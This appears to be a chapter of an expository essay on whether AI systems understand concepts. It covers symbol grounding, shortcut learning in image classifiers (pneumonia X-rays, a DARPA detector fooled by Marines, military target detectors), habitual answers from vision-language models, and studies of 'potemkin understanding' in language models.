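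A toxicologist understands poison in much more detail than the parent does. She knows that methanol does most of its damage after the liver has turned it into formic acid, so she can see why doctors have treated methanol poisoning with ordinary alcohol, which occupies the enzyme that would otherwise break down the methanol. If understanding "poison" required this much knowledge, hardly anyone would understand it. *Explicating objectual understanding* sensibly treats understanding as a matter of degree, with the context determining how much is enough. On this view, the parent understands "poison" well enough for a kitchen but not for an emergency ward.

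Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig think understanding depends mainly on seeing how pieces of information are connected. These links include some that a causal map leaves out, such as that poisoning a neighbour is a crime and that medicines can be poisons at the wrong dose. The parent has many such links, the student has one isolated sentence, and the scanner has no links at all. Kvanvig also thinks that someone can acquire these links by luck. In his example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dyslexic reader's misreadings turn a history book full of errors into a true account, and he holds that she could come to understand the history. Duncan Pritchard disagrees because he thinks the grasp has to come from a reliable source or method. If Kvanvig is right, the odd way in which a language model acquires its links, by predicting text, doesn't by itself rule out understanding.

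On the compression account, someone who understands has replaced a pile of cases with a rule. The saving is measurable. A clerk could record which of 1,000 bottles hold poison in 1,000 yes-or-no entries. Or she could write down a rule and list its exceptions. Picking out one bottle among 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the rule itself takes 50 to state and has 20 exceptions, the total is

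50 + 20 × 10 = 250

In the warehouse, the rule "skull means poison" has no exceptions and is shorter than anything a toxicologist would write. In a kitchen it has many exceptions, such as bleach and dishwasher tablets, which carry no skull. If we judge understanding by compression, we will therefore correctly conclude that the scanner doesn't understand "poison" only if we include cases from outside the warehouse.

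On all four accounts, the parent understands the term better. A person who understands a term on one account usually understands it on the others, so it rarely matters which account is right. Queloz and Beckmann argue, from evidence about the inner workings of language models, that a model can meet some of the accounts without meeting the others.

### Words explained by other words

A student with a remarkable memory could learn every sentence in the library that mentions poison. He would have far more connections than the parent, but they would all be between words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether such connections could ever give words meaning. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to other entries, much as an English dictionary might send a reader from "poison" to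 "toxic" and back to "poisonous".

Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the problem to text, because written words are also symbols and don't contain their meanings.

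The argument resembles Searle's Chinese room, but Harnad was less pessimistic. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's target included neural networks, whereas Harnad aimed only at programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and thought that combining the two could solve the problem. His proposal, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out, has three layers:

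1. Iconic representations are copies of what reaches the senses, such as the pattern a horse makes on the retina.
2. Categorical representations keep only the features that mark out a category, such as whatever all views of horses have in common.
3. Names for those categories are elementary symbols. Other words get their meaning from combinations of them.

"Poison" presumably belongs among the combinations. Nobody can see that a liquid is poisonous, and the parent has probably never been poisoned or watched it happen. But she has drunk things and been ill, and she knows about death, so she can work out the rest of the meaning from what people have told her. Harnad's proposal doesn't require people to have directly experienced everything they can talk about.

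Harnad adds in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that words that looked like the things they stand for would raise no grounding problem, because the resemblance would supply the link. The skull on the label looks like a skull, but only convention connects it with poison, and pirates flew it for other reasons. The scanner's beep is connected through a camera to skulls rather than poison, just as the robot's "probable terrorist" was connected to guns. So a system can have a kind of grounding and still lack the concept that its label names.

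### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied Harnad's worry to language models in 2020, with a thought experiment that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, retell. Two people are stranded on separate islands and write to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually starts to impersonate one of them. This works for small talk. Then the other islander asks for help in fending off a bear, and the octopus, which has never had access to anything the words refer to, can't help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, however large it grows. The reasoning is roughly this:

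1. Meaning connects words with something outside language.
2. A model trained on text receives only the words.
3. So nothing in its training can teach it the connection.

The bear example adds a prediction that the impostor will be found out, which has held up poorly for language models. The octopus could learn only from two castaways' chatter, while a language model has trained on many descriptions of bear attacks and poisonings and can give sensible advice about both. But the argument's three steps don't rely on the prediction. If they are sound, the model doesn't understand its advice, however good that advice is.

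Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen deny that each speaker must connect a word to its referent for herself. According to van Duijn and colleagues, they argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without ever having perceived them, because they belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. Most people who say "arsenic" couldn't pick it out from a row of white powders, but they are still talking about arsenic. Language models trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to things in the same way.

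Training on a community's text may not amount to belonging to that community. A parrot that squawks "arsenic" also picked the word up from the community, but few people would say that it was talking about arsenic. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they have shown only that a model's words can refer, which is less than showing that the model understands them. When the student recites "arsenic is a poison", his words refer to arsenic and poison, but he may have no idea what follows from that.

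Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the first step. They hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. "Justice", "prime number" and "quark" have no direct grounding in perception, and text contains many of the relations that give them meaning. "Civilian" looks like a word of this kind. Civilians have no distinctive colour or shape, and the law defines the word mainly in terms of "combatant".

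But the relations between words may not fix what the words stand for. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every book ever written, the relations between the two words would hardly change, and a reader who knew them only from books couldn't tell which was which. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a related experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few examples of direction words in a small grid world. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers had rotated the whole world, but it failed when they scrambled the words at random. A team led by Mostafa Abdou found that text-only models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours.

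These results suggest that text can teach the structure and that a few examples are enough to connect it to the world. This is a compromise between Harnad and his critics, in which some grounding is necessary but perhaps very little. The evidence is incomplete, though, because GPT-3 received the grid world as text too. It connected one set of symbols to another and was not tested on navigating a physical room.

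### What pictures and tools add

Many current models train on images as well as text, so the second step of Bender and Koller's argument no longer describes them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a case in which pictures might have helped. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker should answer that she believes it holds chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which often passed the original test, still answered as if she believed the label. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they stated explicitly that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag.

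Keller and Eisenmann attribute the error to the model having learned only from language and never having seen a transparent bag. This is plausible, because people rarely write down what everyone can see. But if a sentence of text could correct the error, the model lacked something that text can supply. GPT-3.5 was also an early model.

Pictures bring problems of their own. Photographs captioned "poison" presumably show a lot of skulls, so a model could learn from them what the scanner detects. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models trained on images have struggled even with basic relations such as "left of" and "under", and that a recent study finds many such weaknesses persist.

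When a model that can run commands deletes a file and then tries to open it, the result confirms or corrects its use of "delete". This feedback is closer to what Harnad asked for than any amount of reading. According to the same textbook, however, the feedback arrives mostly as text, it changes the model's weights only if developers use it for further training, and nothing is at stake for the model. The textbook also says that no known study tests whether acting through tools changes how a model represents words.

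Tools change what the whole system can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Lin stresses that the part that predicts text still did the same job. A model wired to a chemical sensor could likewise do better than the parent with the unlabelled bottle. Whether that improvement is a gain in understanding depends on whether the sensor counts as part of what understands. The same question applies to a chemist and her instruments.

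### Three positions on the word

Queloz and Beckmann divide the current debate into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" freely apply words like "understanding" to language models. "Deflationists", such as Bender, want to speak only of statistics and pattern-matching. "Indifferentists" think the question is idle as long as the outputs are good, a view that Queloz and Beckmann find more often in practice than in print. The first label is a little unfair. It covers Mandelkern and Linzen, whose claim was about what words refer to, and one can think that a model understands something without thinking that it resembles a person.

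In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Some writers take neither side. Lin credits models with functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have the human kind, which involves a body and experience. Keller and Eisenmann warn against dismissing machine cognition just because the training objective is simple.

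In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) gives a more principled reason than the indifferentists do for setting the question aside. He holds that words are used correctly or incorrectly only within human practice, where people make commitments, challenge one another and answer for their mistakes. A model's outputs enter this practice, but the model takes on no commitments, and greater capability wouldn't change that. This is a good reason to hold people responsible for what they do with an output, but it doesn't help the parent decide whether to believe a model that has told her the liquid is harmless.

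### Whether trust needs the notion

Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient and receives an unexpected diagnosis. They suppose that she tries to decide whether to trust it without asking what the model understands, and they argue that she can't avoid that question.

Test scores are not enough to tell a doctor whether to trust a model's diagnosis, because two models could both score 95% while one relies on shortcuts that will fail on her patient. Results on similar patients are not enough either, because which patients are similar depends on which disease this one has, and that is what she wants to find out. So she has to ask how the model reached its answer: whether the answer depends on what actually causes the disease, whether it would stay the same if irrelevant details changed, whether it fits the model's answers about treatment,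 and whether the model has found a general rule. These questions correspond to the four accounts of understanding. If she calls a process that meets these criteria "pattern-matching that tracks structure", she is still using the concept of understanding under a different name.

The point about similar patients is hard to rebut. But she can check the answer itself, regardless of its source. She can order a blood test, and the parent can send the bottle to a laboratory. She can also change how she uses the model. Lin describes a randomized trial from 2024 in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points above doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial, doctor and model assessed each case separately and the model then wrote a synthesis. The doctors' accuracy rose to between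 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. This gain didn't depend on establishing what GPT-4 understood. The doctors presumably still had to decide which assessment to believe when the two differed, and with no time for a blood test they would face Queloz and Beckmann's question again.

A deflationist could also accept the whole argument and still refuse to use the word "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann define a model's understanding in terms of "sound circuitry", meaning internal mechanisms that mirror the structure of the subject and control the answer. McDermott, who wanted to rename "UNDERSTAND" as "G0034", would probably have asked why they don't just say "sound circuitry". When people say that a colleague understands something, they expect her to be able to explain it and to notice her own mistakes, and Queloz and Beckmann themselves warn that models often don't meet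 such expectations. They keep the word because it guides trust, but it might lead readers to misplace their trust if they expect the same of models.

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcomes a canary sooner than it overcomes a person. They trusted the birds with their lives, though nobody supposed that a canary understood "poison". Yet the canary passes the doctor's first test, since its collapse depends on the gas itself and not on a proxy such as a label. It is much easier to believe that a process can deserve trust without understanding than that the canary understands. The trust was reasonable because people understood what the bird responds to.

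Queloz and Beckmann could reply that the miners had only one question and asked it in conditions they knew well. The doctor consults the model because her case is unusual, so she can't list in advance the conditions under which its answers hold. This reply seems right, but it limits their argument to systems that people consult on cases nobody has foreseen. A device that sorted people into civilians and combatants would not need to understand those terms if its users knew what it responded to and when that would mislead them, as the miners did with the canary.

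## Success in a narrow domain and failure outside it

People who use a recogniser often know its error rate but not what the program responds to, whereas miners who used canaries knew that the birds respond to carbon monoxide. The error rate holds only for cases like those in the test.

### What a test score covers

Engineers usually shuffle their labelled pictures before setting some aside for testing, so the test pictures are a fair sample of the whole collection. If the network gets 50 out of 1,000 test pictures wrong, its error rate on further pictures from the same source is very probably between 3.5% and 6.5%. This estimate doesn't apply to pictures from other sources.

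An error rate is an average over different kinds of cases, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose that a recogniser gets 2% of daylight pictures wrong and 40% of night pictures. If 95% of the test pictures show daylight, the error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%

The same program has an error rate of 21% for a patrol that works half its hours in the dark. The patrol's conditions are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it handles in use.

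A shift can also leave the pictures alone and change what they are evidence of. Suppose that a recogniser has learned "rifle means fighter" in a region where 95 of every 100 people with rifles are fighters. If it finds rifles perfectly, 95% of its "fighter" labels are right. Then an army moves it to a district where 20 fighters and 180 herders carry rifles. It labels all 200 of them fighters, and the share of correct labels is

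20 / (20 + 180) = 10%

The program hasn't changed, and it still finds every rifle. Engineers could build a warning for night pictures, because dark pictures look different from the training pictures. A warning for herders would be much harder to build, because a rifle looks the same on a herder's shoulder as on a fighter's.

### How a network learns a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks come from relying on rules like this one. Other researchers had studied these failures under various names. As an illustration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to that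 of random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned to tell them apart by position instead of appearance.

A network could sort the training pictures by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work equally well on test pictures with the same arrangement, so such a test can't show which one the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes this kind of test and fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. Nothing in the training pictures made shape a better rule than the other two, but people expect a network to use shape because they would.

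The training procedure helps to explain the result. Once the network gives nearly all of its score to the correct label, the penalty is close to zero, and learning a second feature would barely reduce it. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, couldn't have taken this particular shortcut. But convolutional networks take other shortcuts, and some have failed to recognise cows on a beach because the cows in their training pictures mostly stood on grass.

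### Pneumonia and the metal token

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) traced a shortcut in a network that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. They trained it on scans from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on other scans from both and on scans from a third system in Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

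The network scored 0.931 on the mixed scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. It also scored much lower when the mixed scans were separated by source, with 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH.

The likely explanation is that pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other. 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans. About 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Consider all pairs of one scan with pneumonia and one without. A program that ignores the patient and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan gets 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of these pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both scans come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. The total is about 0.86, and Zech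 and colleagues got 0.861 when they ran this check on their test scans.

A network could use this trick only if it could tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained a separate network to do so, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the scans from each hospital. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the scan to mark left or right. Covering the token wouldn't have helped much, because most regions of a typical NIH scan were each enough alone to identify the hospital.

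This still didn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue. So the researchers made five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied each hospital's share of the cases, then trained a new network on each set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
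| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in pneumonia rates between the training hospitals grew, the networks did better on scans from those hospitals but worse on scans from Indiana. When the rates were equal, the gap in performance almost disappeared. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a clue to the disease.

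A test at a new hospital would have exposed this shortcut. After finding similar problems in systems that detect COVID-19, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) warn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such a test won't expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, for example, so a network can learn to detect the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that shortcuts based on common medical practice might work at many hospitals and still be of little use, since the patient who most needs the diagnosis doesn't have a tube yet. The rifle rule could likewise pass tests in several regions if fighters carried most of the rifles in each.

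### The Marines and the cardboard box

Soldiers, unlike pneumonia, may disguise themselves to avoid detection. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts an example from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. As part of its Squad X programme, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot before it detected them.

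According to Phil Root, a DARPA official, the machine didn't detect any of the people approaching it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two approached under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

This is one official's recollection of one day, with no figures on how often the system detected people who walked up normally, so it can't give a failure rate. Scharre told Task and Purpose that the result didn't indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone today. But a single case is enough to refute a claim that a system detects people however they approach. This failure is also what one would expect if six days of walking Marines had taught the system to detect walking. A human guard who had never seen anyone hide in a box would probably still have noticed a box coming towards her, because she knows that boxes don't move by themselves.

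### Military images in 2026

Newer recognisers are much better, but armies have few military pictures to train them on, so they would like to use detectors that others have trained on civilian pictures. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of these detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The footage was new and private, so no developer could have used it for training. The detectors only had to draw a box around each object and label it "person" or "vehicle", and a tank and a bus both counted as vehicles.

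The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and marks less of anything else. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The best detector scored 29.3%. Under a stricter overlap rule, no detector scored above 10% on small objects filmed from the air (up to 32 × 32 pixels), although some exceeded 60% on people who took up at least 96 × 96 pixels.

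Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military pictures is still crucial. They may well be right, but they didn't train any detector on such pictures for comparison, and small objects are hard to find in any footage. Some boxes also failed because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to someone who wanted to know whether a tank was there.

A recogniser with good average accuracy can still fail in particular conditions. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a classifier of military vehicles on 289 images from three videos shot in Ukraine. Its accuracy was about 78% overall, with 81% on the first video, 88% on the third and only 45% on the second, which was of low quality.

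The researchers wanted to find such weak spots without having people go through every mistake. Their method uses vision-language models, which are trained on pictures and text. One model turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. They subtract the average list for each class of object, which should leave mostly the surroundings, and a program groups the pictures by what remains. Another model then describes each group in a few words.

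The method worked fairly well on photographs of 93 breeds of dog. The dog classifier was 90% accurate overall, and the method found a small group of blurred, cluttered pictures on which the classifier was only 71% accurate. When the researchers added artificial rain, snow, blur and black bars, the classifier's accuracy fell to 38%, and the method grouped the pictures largely by type of damage. The method was much less informative about military vehicles. Most of the Ukrainian groups simply matched the videos, and the description of the group from the poor-quality video didn't mention the quality. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too few military vehicles in training, mostly against similar backgrounds. If so, a distribution shift also weakened the method, which was meant to find the effects of such shifts.

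A third group of engineers, Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, ran a simulation in which a vision-language model directs four robots that defend an area (*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, 2026). Each approaching object has a 70% chance of being a hostile drone, a 15% chance of being a bird and a 15% chance of being a civilian drone. The model has to identify the object from a picture and choose whether to send a robot after it. The engineers tried three small models in 80 games each. In all 240 games, the models sent a robot after a bird at most once. They sent robots after civilian drones far more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 134 times. In one case, its stated reason was that the civilian drone "appears to be a hostile drone".

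At the odds the engineers set, 80 games should contain only about 25 civilian drones, so many of the 134 decisions must have been against the same drones. The engineers also chose civilian drones that looked like the hostile ones, and they stress that the simulation is crude. It does not measure the error rate of a real weapon. But it suggests that the models succeeded with birds by relying on an easy cue, the bird's outline, and that this success did not predict how they would do when civilian and hostile drones had matching outlines.

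### Answering from habit

A vision-language model has trained on a far greater variety of pictures than a detector of people and vehicles, but it may still give the usual answer when a particular picture shows something else. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a third leg to a chicken, and asked five leading models of the time to count such features. The models had answered every question about the originals correctly. On the altered pictures their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers were the usual ones. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the familiar setting seems to have prompted the familiar answer.

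Newer models still often miscount the parts of familiar things when the number is unusual. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one with the wrong number of ears, legs, wheels or other parts. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, which suggests that poor counting wasn't the main cause.

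The researchers turned off the models' reasoning for this test, which probably made the result worse than it would be in ordinary use. But when they let four open models reason first, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by only about four points.

Closer views don't reliably help models either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 78.3% on ordinary pictures but 46.7% on altered ones. Cropping and enlarging the relevant part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it did little for several open models and made some worse. The questions reminded the models of what is usually true, so the test partly measured how easily a reminder misleads them. *CounterCount* and this study both tested altered objects for which the usual answer is well known. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models did little better than chance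 on pictures in which an object's function or state was wrong.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures from which the researchers had removed a part, but for no more than about a third of those to which they had added one. If the same is true of pictures of soldiers, a model used in a weapon might report a rifle that a surrendering man has already thrown away. None of these researchers tested that.

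### Whether people do any better

People and animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student who memorises a chapter on Hannibal and does better in a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who tried to understand it. They also describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Soldiers who had served in the region where fighters carry most of the rifles might also mistake every armed herder for a fighter. Using a shortcut doesn't prove a lack of understanding, because nearly everyone uses them.

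This is a good objection to treating every shortcut as proof that a machine understands nothing. It is less convincing as a claim that people and machines are in the same position, because people often notice when a shortcut has stopped working. The people in the counting study saw each picture for only a few seconds and still got nearly all of the altered ones right, though their score is a majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some pictures had unrealistic numbers of parts and asked them to count only what they saw, the models' average rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. The people hardly improved, because they were already counting what they saw.

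A sergeant can tell new arrivals that the herders in this district carry rifles. They can use this information at once and infer more from it, such as that a man with a rifle and forty goats is probably a herder. The rifle recogniser takes only pictures as input, so engineers would have to retrain it. A vision-language model would accept the sergeant's sentence, but the counting results give some reason to doubt that it would use the information fully. Those results don't show how well a frightened soldier would do, since the people tested were counting ears and wheels in safety.

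### Whether broader training closes the gaps

The failures so far might only show that the training was too narrow. On this view, engineers can fix them by adding the missing cases to the training data, such as somersaulting Marines, armed herders and scans from Indiana.

Three studies support this. When Zech and colleagues balanced their data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for shortcuts in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In the collection assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast revealed which patients were ill. The three curated by medical professionals showed no such shortcuts. In most of the open-model families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models did better on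 the altered pictures.

Better-chosen data helped in the X-ray cases, but more data may not. Geirhos and colleagues write that shortcuts rarely disappear when developers simply add data, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes the same point about medical images. Combining two hospitals' scans created the hospital shortcut, since a network trained on one hospital's scans has no second hospital to distinguish from the first. The network trained on both hospitals' scans scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network (0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725), but with only 39 cases of pneumonia, the difference may be due to chance. The broader training may have improved the network somewhat but raised its test score by much more than the improvement warranted.

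Broader training can also lower performance elsewhere. When Liezenga and colleagues trained one of their detectors further on drone footage of Chinese cities, its score on military footage from the air rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, but its score on footage from the ground fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. Someone also has to think of the missing cases before they come up, and engineers who had added somersaults to the Squad X data might still not have thought of the fir tree.

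Armed herders are a harder problem than somersaults. Suppose that the engineers combine pictures of the 100 armed people in the first region with pictures of the 200 in the herding district. Of these 300 people, 115 are fighters, so a network that goes by the rifle alone would learn that an armed person has a 38% chance of being a fighter, when the actual share is 95% in the first region and 10% in the district. A network that could also recognise the landscape might learn both figures and do very well in a test on pictures from both places. But it would have learned the hospital shortcut again, and in a third district both figures could be wrong. To tell a fighter from a herder there, it would need evidence about what the person was doing or whose orders he followed, which a thousand more pictures of men with rifles might not contain.

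## Whether language models grasp the concepts they define

The leading language models of 2026 handle a much wider range of inputs and tasks than a recogniser that sorts people by their rifles, which has one kind of input and one job. Developers wrap a model in a program that lets it run code, search the web and use the results in its next step. Van Duijn and colleagues call this program a harness.

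Scores have also risen, and some of the remaining apparent failures are due to errors in the tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited cases from six physics tests in which models had apparently gone wrong, and found that the test was mistaken in 63% of them. On the corrected questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% when it had four attempts at each. This scoring is generous, because a model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 94% (1 − 0.5⁴) if the attempts were independent. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a collection of problems from materials research, the newer GPT-6 Astra did best of the five general-purpose models compared, but there were 129 problems that no general-purpose model solved.

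Little reason remains to think that language models mimic people just by repeating stored text. Some test answers may have leaked into the training data, but in May an OpenAI model solved an open problem in mathematics that had no published answer to copy. A model might still define a word perfectly and then use it in ways that don't fit the definition.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

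Teachers often conclude from a handful of good answers that a student understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so one question can expose it.

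The table shows which poems would count as haiku under each of four ideas of what a haiku is. Suppose that people hold only the first three ideas.

| Idea of a haiku | 5-7-5 poem about snow | 4-6-4 poem about snow | 5-7-5 poem about a frog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-7-5 syllables (correct) | yes | no | yes |
| 5-8-5 syllables | no | no | no |
| Any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| 5-7-5 syllables, but never about frogs | yes | no | no |

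A person who accepts the first snow poem and rejects the second must have the correct idea, because each question rules out one of the two mistakes. The two questions form a keystone set, a minimal set of questions that a person will answer all correctly only if they understand the concept. A machine with the idea in the fourth row would also pass, but it would then reject Bashō's haiku about a frog. That rejection is a potemkin, a model's misuse of a concept after it has passed a test that would show understanding in a human. The name comes from the fake village fronts that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have put up to impress Catherine the Great.

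In symbols, an interpretation f gives 1 to every piece of text that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set for which

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if its interpretation agrees with the correct one, f*, on every question in the test set S but differs from f* somewhere else. So an exam designed for people reliably tests a model only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do. Otherwise, the chance of passing without understanding the concept, which is close to zero for a person, could be anything for a model.

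The argument relies on a slightly idealised picture of people. A student who has memorised a definition of "poison" may still be unable to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues grant that a teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing he understands it.

### What the potemkin study measured

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct.

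The models then had to use the concepts. They classified examples, such as deciding whether a pair of words makes a slant rhyme, generated examples that met given conditions, and edited examples to make them fit the concept or not. For the literary questions, the researchers wrote some examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training ended. Economics PhD students supplied the examples from game theory. For the biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

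The potemkin rate is based on the share of questions a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives wrong answers half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classification to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. They didn't double the other two rates. The models therefore got 27.5% of the classification answers wrong, which was their lowest error rate on the three tasks. The table gives the shares of wrong answers without doubling.

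| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it was asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked separately, it said that the two words don't rhyme. A person would be unlikely to give all three answers.

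The averages are harder to interpret than the example, because Mancoridis and colleagues give no scores for people. They respond to the worry that the tasks were too hard by listing mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. But people may make some of the other mistakes too, especially when judging whether a stranger on Reddit was showing a particular bias. An error rate of 27.5% would be stronger evidence of misunderstanding if psychology students got 5% of the same questions wrong than if they got 25% wrong.

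The researchers also simulated a stricter exam, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better afterwards. But to count as having understood a concept, a model had to answer ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right in only about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰).

### Wrong ideas and conflicting ideas

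A model that misuses a concept might have one wrong idea of it or several that conflict. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases. o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, did so in about 1.5%.

They also ran an automatic test in which a model that had answered a question correctly wrote new questions about the same concept, answered them, and marked its own answers. Claude 3.5, for example, correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a new one about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong.

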